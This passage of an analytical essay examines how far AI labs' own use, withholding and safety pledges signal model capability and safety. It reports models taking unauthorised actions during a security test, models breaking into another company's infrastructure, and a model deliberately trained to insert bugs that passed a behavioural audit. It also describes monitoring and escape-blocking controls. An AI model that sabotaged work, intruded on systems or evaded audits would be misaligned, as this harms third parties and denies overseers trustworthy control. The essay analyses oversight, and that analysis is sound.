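Employees also have different habits from customers. An engineer who knows about the setting for longer thinking will turn it back up, whereas Anthropic found that most customers kept the lower default even after it added notices about it. Staff who don't pay for the model have little reason to notice that an allowance is running out sooner. They may also work mostly on code they know well. In June, Fortune (2026) urged caution about one striking story of what Claude could do, because the developer was an elite programmer working on a project he had created.

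A lab can therefore use its own product sincerely, heavily and at its own expense without showing customers how the product will work for them. This use tests the version staff run, on their own tasks and with their own skills and settings. When an engineer says that Claude Code worked well all month, customers have reason to ask whether the engineer was using the same version they have.

### Stopping the attack and fixing the flaw

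The premise of Newport's joke is that a model that can find flaws can also fix them. But for some companies, finding flaws has never been the hard part. Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) in April that his team had "a pile of them that we just don't fix".

In August 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a test of AI repairs to six serious flaws in well-known software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. The flaws were too recent for the models to have seen the official repairs in training, and each repair involved several parts of the code. Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 6,480 attempts. The researchers excluded 400 of these because a model seemed to have looked up the answer.

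1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26.0% of the remaining patches fixed the flaw without doing harm. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. The success rate was 31% with correct guidance about the flaw and 15% with wrong guidance.

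The security firm Trail of Bits called the study misleading. According to Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the firm objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the models ran at their default settings rather than their highest. Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) that blocked the supplied attack, but acknowledged that blocking one attack is not a full repair.

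Neither side is neutral. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to repair open-source software, and 1Password's paper criticised two of that project's patches. Hussain (2026) points out in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the paper's authors had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits.

The grading was also weak, since the two models graded their own and each other's patches. Their grades matched the researchers' only 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that takes this figure from the paper. For the Linux flaw, 248 of 783 patches contained the same bug as the kernel maintainers' first fix, and the graders caught only 24 of them. The misleading prompts would make the 26% too low, while the missed bugs would make it too high. The study also has no human comparison,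 so it can't show that people would have done better.

Two university studies give more reliable evidence. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University test of AI patches for 112 real bugs. The researchers checked whether each patch stopped the crash and passed the tests that the software's maintainers had written for the real fix. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026), from the University of Maryland, selects flaws whose cause is away from where the program crashes. It tries other inputs that could trigger each flaw and checks that the program still handles ordinary inputs correctly.

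| Test | Stopped the known attack or crash | Passed the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password's six complex flaws | 86%, by Trail of Bits' count | 26%, by 1Password's |
| Northwestern, newest Claude model tested | About 90% | About 61% |
| PatchBench, three best agents | Over 97% | Roughly half |

A model can stop a crash without removing its cause. In an example from Northwestern, two patches for a bug in the programming language PHP both pass PHP's existing tests. One corrects the logic. The other reports an error whenever the input looks unusual, which prevents the crash but also breaks requests that PHP is supposed to handle.

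Suppose a lab's model finds 1,000 flaws in the lab's own code and writes a patch for each, but only 600 of the patches are sound. Most of the other 400 will look sound too, because they stop the original attack. Somebody who understands the code has to check all 1,000, and until then the product still contains flaws the lab knows about. 1Password paid only two to three dollars for each attempt at a patch, which covered automated validation but not confirming that the repair was complete. When 1Password asked the labs for comment, Anthropic replied that models now write patches faster than people can verify them, and that experts should remain the final reviewers.

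### What a clean scan leaves behind

Even if Anthropic had searched Claude Code with Mythos Preview and fixed everything it found, outsiders could still have discovered serious flaws. In November 2026 the security vendor Echo published a test in which three models searched the same three open-source projects with the same harness. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They produced 446 findings, and 121 remained after Echo removed duplicates, false alarms and problems that nobody could reach. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that only one of the 121 was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and the other 100 were each found by a single model.

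We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how many flaws all three models missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, from how many of the same fish turn up in repeated catches. Suppose the models search independently and each has the same chance, *p*, of finding any given flaw. The chance that exactly two of them find it is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance that exactly one does is 3*p*(1 − *p*)². The ratio of the first to the second is *p*/(1 − *p*). In Echo's test that ratio was 20 to 100, or 0.2, so *p* is one-sixth.

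The probability that all three models miss a given flaw would then be (5/6)³, or about 58%. The 121 flaws they found would be 42% of a total of roughly 290, leaving nearly 170 undiscovered. On these assumptions, we would expect all three models to have between one and two flaws in common, which fits Echo's result of one.

The true number could be quite different. If the models specialise in different kinds of flaws, their findings will overlap less, and the estimate will be too high. False alarms that survived Echo's checks would also inflate it, because different models seldom make the same mistake. If some flaws are too subtle for any of the models, the estimate will be too low. Echo also has an interest in the result, since its co-founder used it to argue that companies need continuous testing and repair.

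The software company Okta scanned hundreds of its repositories using two models and four procedures. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) reports that different procedures tended to find different types of flaw. A scan that finds nothing may therefore have missed flaws that another model or procedure might find.

Echo's result considerably weakens Newport's inference. If even a leading model finds only a sixth of the flaws in a program, a company could scan a program with 60 flaws, fix the ten that the model found, and leave 50 for outsiders to find. The result also weakens any lab's claim that a scan by its best model proves its product is secure. In Echo's test, the downloadable GLM-5.3 found real issues that Mythos had missed, although it cost only $22 to run, compared with $303 for Mythos.

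### Claims that a bug can refute

A single serious bug refutes a claim that an AI builds and maintains a product flawlessly without human help, but not a claim about the share of bugs it catches. Cherny has said that Anthropic's most expensive form of automated review, in which a team of Claudes checks the code, catches "pretty much every bug", according to Fortune. If that means 99%, and people and models together introduce 400 bugs a month, four would still get through each month. If customers found 40 new ones every month, review could be catching no more than 90%, and Cherny's claim would be wrong. But outsiders can't do this calculation unless the lab publishes how many bugs its reviews catch.

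Bugs in Claude Code don't invalidate the flaws the model has found in other software. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was real, and a lab whose model can find such flaws may still miss many in its own product.

Some bugs would be strong evidence against the model. Suppose a lab announced that its best model had searched the lab's own product and reliably caught a certain kind of flaw, and outsiders then found several serious flaws of that kind. If this happened to 20% of labs with strong models and 60% of labs with weak ones, it would lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that the model was strong from 30% to about 13%. Anthropic reported no such search of Claude Code in its May update on Project Glasswing, so critics would learn more by asking whether it has done one than by counting Claude Code's bugs.

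## Do costly-signal arguments work for safety claims?

A lab that boasts about its model's programming wants outsiders to think more highly of the model. Safety claims are harder to interpret because a lab can gain from making its model look either dangerous or safe. Anthropic made both kinds of claim in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It said it was holding the model back mainly because of the model's hacking skills, but it also judged that the risk of catastrophe remained low.

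The two statements are compatible, since the second was mostly about other dangers, such as biological weapons and the model acting against its makers' wishes. But the lab benefits from each in a different way. People who believe a model is too dangerous to release will also believe it is extremely capable, which attracts investors and gets the lab a hearing from governments. If a model is believed to be safe enough, people will buy it and connect it to their own systems, and regulators will have less reason to interfere.

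### What Anthropic gave up in April

Two days after the announcement, the podcast host Wiblin (2026) argued in *How scary is Claude Mythos?* that holding back Mythos Preview was "quite a costly" decision. Anthropic's annual revenue rate had just grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months with a weaker model. Wiblin thought Mythos Preview would probably push it into the hundreds of billions, and inferred that the company must have believed the danger was real. A forum post, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, also called the decision "a very strong signal".

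Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up by waiting. It released Claude Fable 5 about two months later. If an April release would immediately have raised its annual revenue rate from $30 billion to $200 billion, the delay cost about $28 billion. If the rate would have risen only to $40 billion, the delay cost about $1.7 billion. Wiblin doesn't explain how he arrived at hundreds of billions. But Anthropic may have expected a longer wait, and so a larger loss, when it made the decision, and a signal's credibility depends on what the sender expects to lose.

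Even a very large loss would not settle the matter. In Spence's model of education, the signal works because it costs the pretender more. Holding a model back costs the pretender less, because a lab with a mediocre model has few sales to lose. Suppose the publicity from holding a model back is worth 6 to any lab:

| The lab's model | Gain from releasing it | Gain from holding it back | Better choice |
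|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and dangerous | 20 in sales, minus 30 in harm and blame | 6 | Hold back |
| Strong, harmless and cheap to run | 20 in sales | 6 | Release |
| Strong and harmless, but expensive to run | 20 in sales, minus 16 in running costs | 6 | Hold back |
| Weak | 3 in sales | 6 | Hold back |

If a lab holds its model back, outsiders can rule out only the possibility that the model is strong, harmless and cheap to run. If the publicity were worth 25, perhaps because the lab was about to sell shares, they couldn't rule out even that. Sceptics of Anthropic's decision have suggested all of these alternatives.

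### Unready, expensive or hyped?

Later events make it very unlikely that the model was weak or unfinished. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show that the model could already find real flaws. When Fable 5 came out in June, the independent developer Willison (2026) spent about five and a half hours testing it and called it "something of a beast". The safeguards were not ready in April, but Anthropic had said so itself.

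It is harder to rule out that the model was too expensive to serve. Some sceptics estimated that it cost five to ten times as much to run as Anthropic's best public model. Nine weeks later the company could offer a model of that class to everybody, but it may have needed those weeks to find more chips or make the model cheaper to run. If its chips were already busy, every sale of Mythos Preview would have displaced a sale of another Claude model, and the company would have given up much less than Wiblin supposed. Anthropic could have been sincere about the danger and also short of chips. In that case it lost little revenue by holding the model back, so the decision is weak evidence of how much it would sacrifice for safety.

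Critics such as Marcus offer the publicity explanation. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he summarises the pattern as "Scare, hype, release" and notes that Anthropic's valuation rose after the April announcement. He also recalls that in 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release and later released it. Several future founders of Anthropic co-wrote that announcement. The timing in 2026 also fits this explanation, since Anthropic sent regulators a draft share registration on 1 June and released Fable 5 eight days later. Masnick (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, thought the truth probably lay between hype and appropriate caution.

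The June release is weaker evidence of hype than Marcus suggests. Anthropic had said in April that it was developing safeguards for later models, so we would expect a release once those were ready if it was telling the truth, as well as if it was exaggerating.

A lab that frightens people for publicity also risks losing its product, as the June shutdown of Anthropic's new models shows. Masnick reports that the shutdown began when somebody found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted the US government. The shutdown doesn't prove that the models were dangerous, because officials may have been reacting partly to Anthropic's own warnings.

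Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If it had warned about safety only to sell shares at the offering, it no longer had that reason to do so. It still benefits from a high share price, and its market value slipped from about $1.76 trillion after the first day to closer to $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). But withholding new products would be an unlikely way to raise the price again.

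The November pause is therefore evidence against the theory that the warnings were only publicity for the offering. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, and labs usually take a few months to release their next model anyway. The pause will cost Anthropic little until customers start leaving for something better.

### The people who quit

Some people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose millions of dollars in shares rather than promise not to criticise it. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety. Nolan reports that he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

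When people give up a fortune to warn about AI, that is good evidence that the fear is more than a marketing invention, since someone who didn't believe the warning would be unlikely to do so. But sincere people can be mistaken, and the public hears from an unrepresentative group. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and those who think the danger is exaggerated have no reason to resign in protest.

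The people who quit can't vouch for the companies they left either. Coxon protested because he thought Anthropic was behaving recklessly. He has given up his job to go with his warning that AI is dangerous, while Anthropic gives the same warning and keeps its revenue. A company could also believe its warnings completely and still build the technology too fast.

Defenders of the labs add that if talking about danger sold products, every lab would do it, and Meta, Mistral and xAI mostly don't. But a reputation for caution may be most valuable to a company whose rivals lack one, so talking about danger could be good marketing for Anthropic and useless for the others.

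Anthropic's share prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law makes this warning less informative than the prospectus's figures on code. Investors can sue a company for omitting a serious risk, but they seldom have grounds to sue it for overstating one. The company would therefore be wise to include the warning whether or not its executives worried about those risks.

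### CSET's example from 2023

Anthropic had held a model back before. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* compares that decision with OpenAI's publication of a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, as two ways of showing a commitment to safety. The card took time and money to produce, and OpenAI risked embarrassment by describing the model's bad behaviour. But CSET thought the card worked less well as a signal to the wider public, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush among its competitors.

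Anthropic, by contrast, didn't release its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classed the revenue Anthropic may have lost as an installment cost and concluded that the delay made the company's commitment to safety more credible. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor.

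The comparison was probably right to favour the 2022 delay over a system card as a signal, since a lab that cares little about safety can easily pay for a system card. Labs now publish these cards routinely, so having one hardly distinguishes a careful lab from a careless one. But outsiders couldn't tell how much Claude would have earned in 2022, or whether it was ready to sell, so that delay was open to some of the same doubts as the one in 2026.

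The delay also led people to expect Anthropic to keep holding models back. A critical essay, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models it described as being at the frontier.

### A promise that was cheap to break

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

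Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, the US political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against theft by the most capable states. An executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

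Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain another of the company's reasons for changing its policy. Under the old policy, a lab that announced it had crossed a threshold would have to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work, so it had a reason to decide that it hadn't crossed one. The promise therefore made the lab's safety assessments less credible, including those that relied on staff surveys.

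Williams and Freund worried at first about Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, because a pause would have been a credible signal that it took the risks seriously. They ended up more positive because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it probably wouldn't keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals. But the goals aren't binding, and the Risk Reports need outside review only in certain cases.

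Critics were angrier about how Anthropic had described the old promise. The policy already had an escape clause, which in its second version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still face consequences for breaking its word.

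A promise constrains a lab only as much as the lab would lose by breaking it. Suppose a lab would lose 50 by pausing and 5, in trust, by breaking its promise to pause. The lab will break the promise, and outsiders who know these numbers should expect that from the start. The promise still has some value, because the lab will keep it when it would lose less than 5 by doing so. This fits Anthropic's account, in which the policy did lead it to build safeguards that it could put in place at reasonable cost.

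Changing its pledge to pause doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the company still ranked first in a safety index, although with a grade of only C+. The index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, so a customer who wanted to punish Anthropic would have had trouble finding a leading lab that had kept a firmer promise. Nine months after the change, investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars. Some may even have preferred a company that was free to continue development.

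It did lose goodwill. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers, the Center for AI Safety, made three charges:

- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself but presents this to investors as a core advantage.
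- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic told Nolan that it was trying to make safety something on which companies compete, and that it remained true to its vision.

Signing a statement requires little sacrifice, and a few of the signatories run other AI companies, so the list of names isn't a costly signal either. Anthropic's explanation confirms the charge about the pause commitment, but the word "quietly" is less fair because Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length.

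CSET's example still accurately describes what Anthropic did in 2022 and 2023, because the company can't get those sales back. It was a poorer guide to what Anthropic would promise later, though not a bad guide to what it did. Six weeks after dropping the commitment, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, which its policy didn't require, according to the system card. Mowshowitz says he has more hope for a stand a lab takes now than for one it says it will take later.

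Anthropic made another stand in July 2026, when it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after its own incident, so neither company fell far behind the other. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long, really costly pause. This one is a modest test of whether Anthropic would, because it lasted only a few weeks and its main competitor also slowed down.

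### Letting the model loose at home

A lab that says its model is safe enough to use can point out that it uses the model itself. It gives the model access to its own code and computers, so it would suffer if the model deleted files or sabotaged research. A lab that takes this risk probably believes the model is safe enough to use.

Anthropic worried that Mythos Preview might damage internal systems, so for the first time it reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting most of its staff use it. Staff then began using an early version on 24 February. In the system card, Anthropic calls the overall risk from the model acting against its makers' wishes very low, but higher than for earlier models. That admission is useful evidence because it makes the product look worse. The company also says it found problems in its safety processes after staff had started using the model, so passing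 the review did not show that those processes were sound.

A lab's use of its own model is weaker evidence of safety when most of the potential harm would fall on others. Suppose using a model saves a lab 10, but misbehaviour by the model would do 200 worth of damage, 40 to the lab and 160 to everyone else. The lab expects to gain from using the model if it thinks the chance of misbehaviour is below 25%. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would use the model only if it thought the chance was below 5%. An outsider who sees the lab using the model can therefore infer only that the lab thinks the chance is below 25%.

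Competition weakens the signal further. If the lab would also lose 20 by falling behind rivals that do use their models, it will go ahead at any chance below 75%. Gan (2026) models this problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the added risk of catastrophe. With illustrative numbers, three racing labs get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. One lab's restraint doesn't slow the others, because they still gain as much from going faster. This supports Anthropic's argument that pausing alone achieves little, but it also means a frightened lab might keep using its model.

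Outsiders have already suffered some of the harm. During an internal test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, several of its models broke into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSET's Helen Toner argued afterwards that oversight should cover companies' internal use of AI as well as testing before release.

Months of trouble-free use would show that a model doesn't misbehave often, but rare misbehaviour is harder to rule out. If a model sabotaged one job in 10,000, a lab could give it 5,000 jobs and still have about a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong, even if staff noticed every act of sabotage, which they might not. Wiblin describes how Anthropic trained a version of Mythos Preview to put bugs into code, then ran its usual behavioural audit. The audit failed to identify the model as untrustworthy, although Anthropic believed its monitoring would catch the bugs later.

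The restrictions a lab puts on its own model may be better evidence of how much it trusts the model than how heavily it uses it. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also built a system that blocks a model when it seems to be trying to escape its test environment. OpenAI added monitors that can trigger an automatic pause. These precautions are sensible, and they suggest that neither company fully trusts its models. If a lab later removed them, that would be some evidence that it had become more confident, though it might just have been in a hurry.

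### When a true warning looks like a trick

Labs could slow down together if they believed each other's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines why they might not believe them. It describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting dangers in its own AI. Each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning from its rival must consider whether the rival is exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

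Selective disclosure makes this suspicion worse. As an illustration (not from the paper), suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous. A test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the AI is dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the first lab commits in advance to running one test and gets an alarming result, its rival should raise its estimate to 60%. But if the first lab might have run five independent tests and shown only the most alarming result, it would have an alarming result to show 99% of the time with dangerous AI and 41% of the time with harmless AI. The rival should then raise its estimate only to about 38%.

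If the rival would stop work only above 50%, it keeps going, even if the first lab ran just one test and reported it honestly, because the rival can't tell whether it did. By trying to make its warning more frightening, the first lab made every warning less believable.

The paper also describes a problem that honesty alone doesn't solve. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it demands so much evidence of danger before acting that even a compelling warning fails to stop it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster won't decisively change the race either, unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by making them liable for damage. This is roughly consistent with the events of summer 2026, when both labs paused for only weeks after their models misbehaved.

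According to the early-warning model, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself, presumably because it would soon catch an exaggeration. This may have made Anthropic more credible in April. Wiblin reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of finding "similar results to Anthropic" with his own company's model, and OpenAI later limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers. This is some confirmation from a competitor that had the means to check, but it is weaker because OpenAI also benefits when people consider its model too powerful for general release.

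### What would a lab have to show?

*Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, summarizes another model of two racing firms, which reaches a similar conclusion about trust. In the model, the firms always race to disaster when trust is low, may either stop at once or race to disaster when it is intermediate, and are very likely to stop when it is high. Fast detection helps, because a firm has less to fear from stopping first if it can quickly see whether its rival has stopped.

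Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had set out what that trust might require in an essay from before the 2024 US election. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, defines an AI system or organisation as benign if it isn't a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should have high confidence in four things:

- The developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal technology that could.
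- Its statements about risks, and about what it does to reduce them, are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about how people use the technology are also complete and accurate.
- It isn't planning to harm anyone, and if that changed, others would see signs early enough to act.

A lab's use of its own AI provides a little evidence for the first of these and almost none for the rest. The requirement that statements be *complete* is especially demanding because it would rule out reporting only the most alarming or only the most reassuring test.

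Brundage recognises that this is hard to prove. The same AI system can do harmless and harmful work, and the evidence may expose trade secrets or private data. A neutral auditor could examine the evidence and confirm a claim without publishing all of it. Regulators could also require the same information from every company, so that no company puts itself at a disadvantage by sharing first. Governments would also need to track large computing projects, because inspecting one project proves little if the company could be running a secret one elsewhere.

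Brundage also proposes rewards for people anywhere in the world who expose false claims, similar to those the SEC pays for reports of financial fraud. Suppose 50 people know that a lab showed its auditors a tamer model than the one it uses, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 39%. If a reward raises each person's chance to 3%, that rises to about 78%. The reward makes lying much riskier. An honest lab loses nothing unless people invent accusations, which Brundage says the scheme would have to guard against.

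Brundage suggests testing such methods in high-profile trials modelled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists checked whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions. The AI trials would begin with companies, and militaries might follow much later. When he wrote, he thought no pre-release testing of a model had come close to his standard. The labs' pauses in 2026 didn't meet it either. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan they were "a good first step" but that the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.
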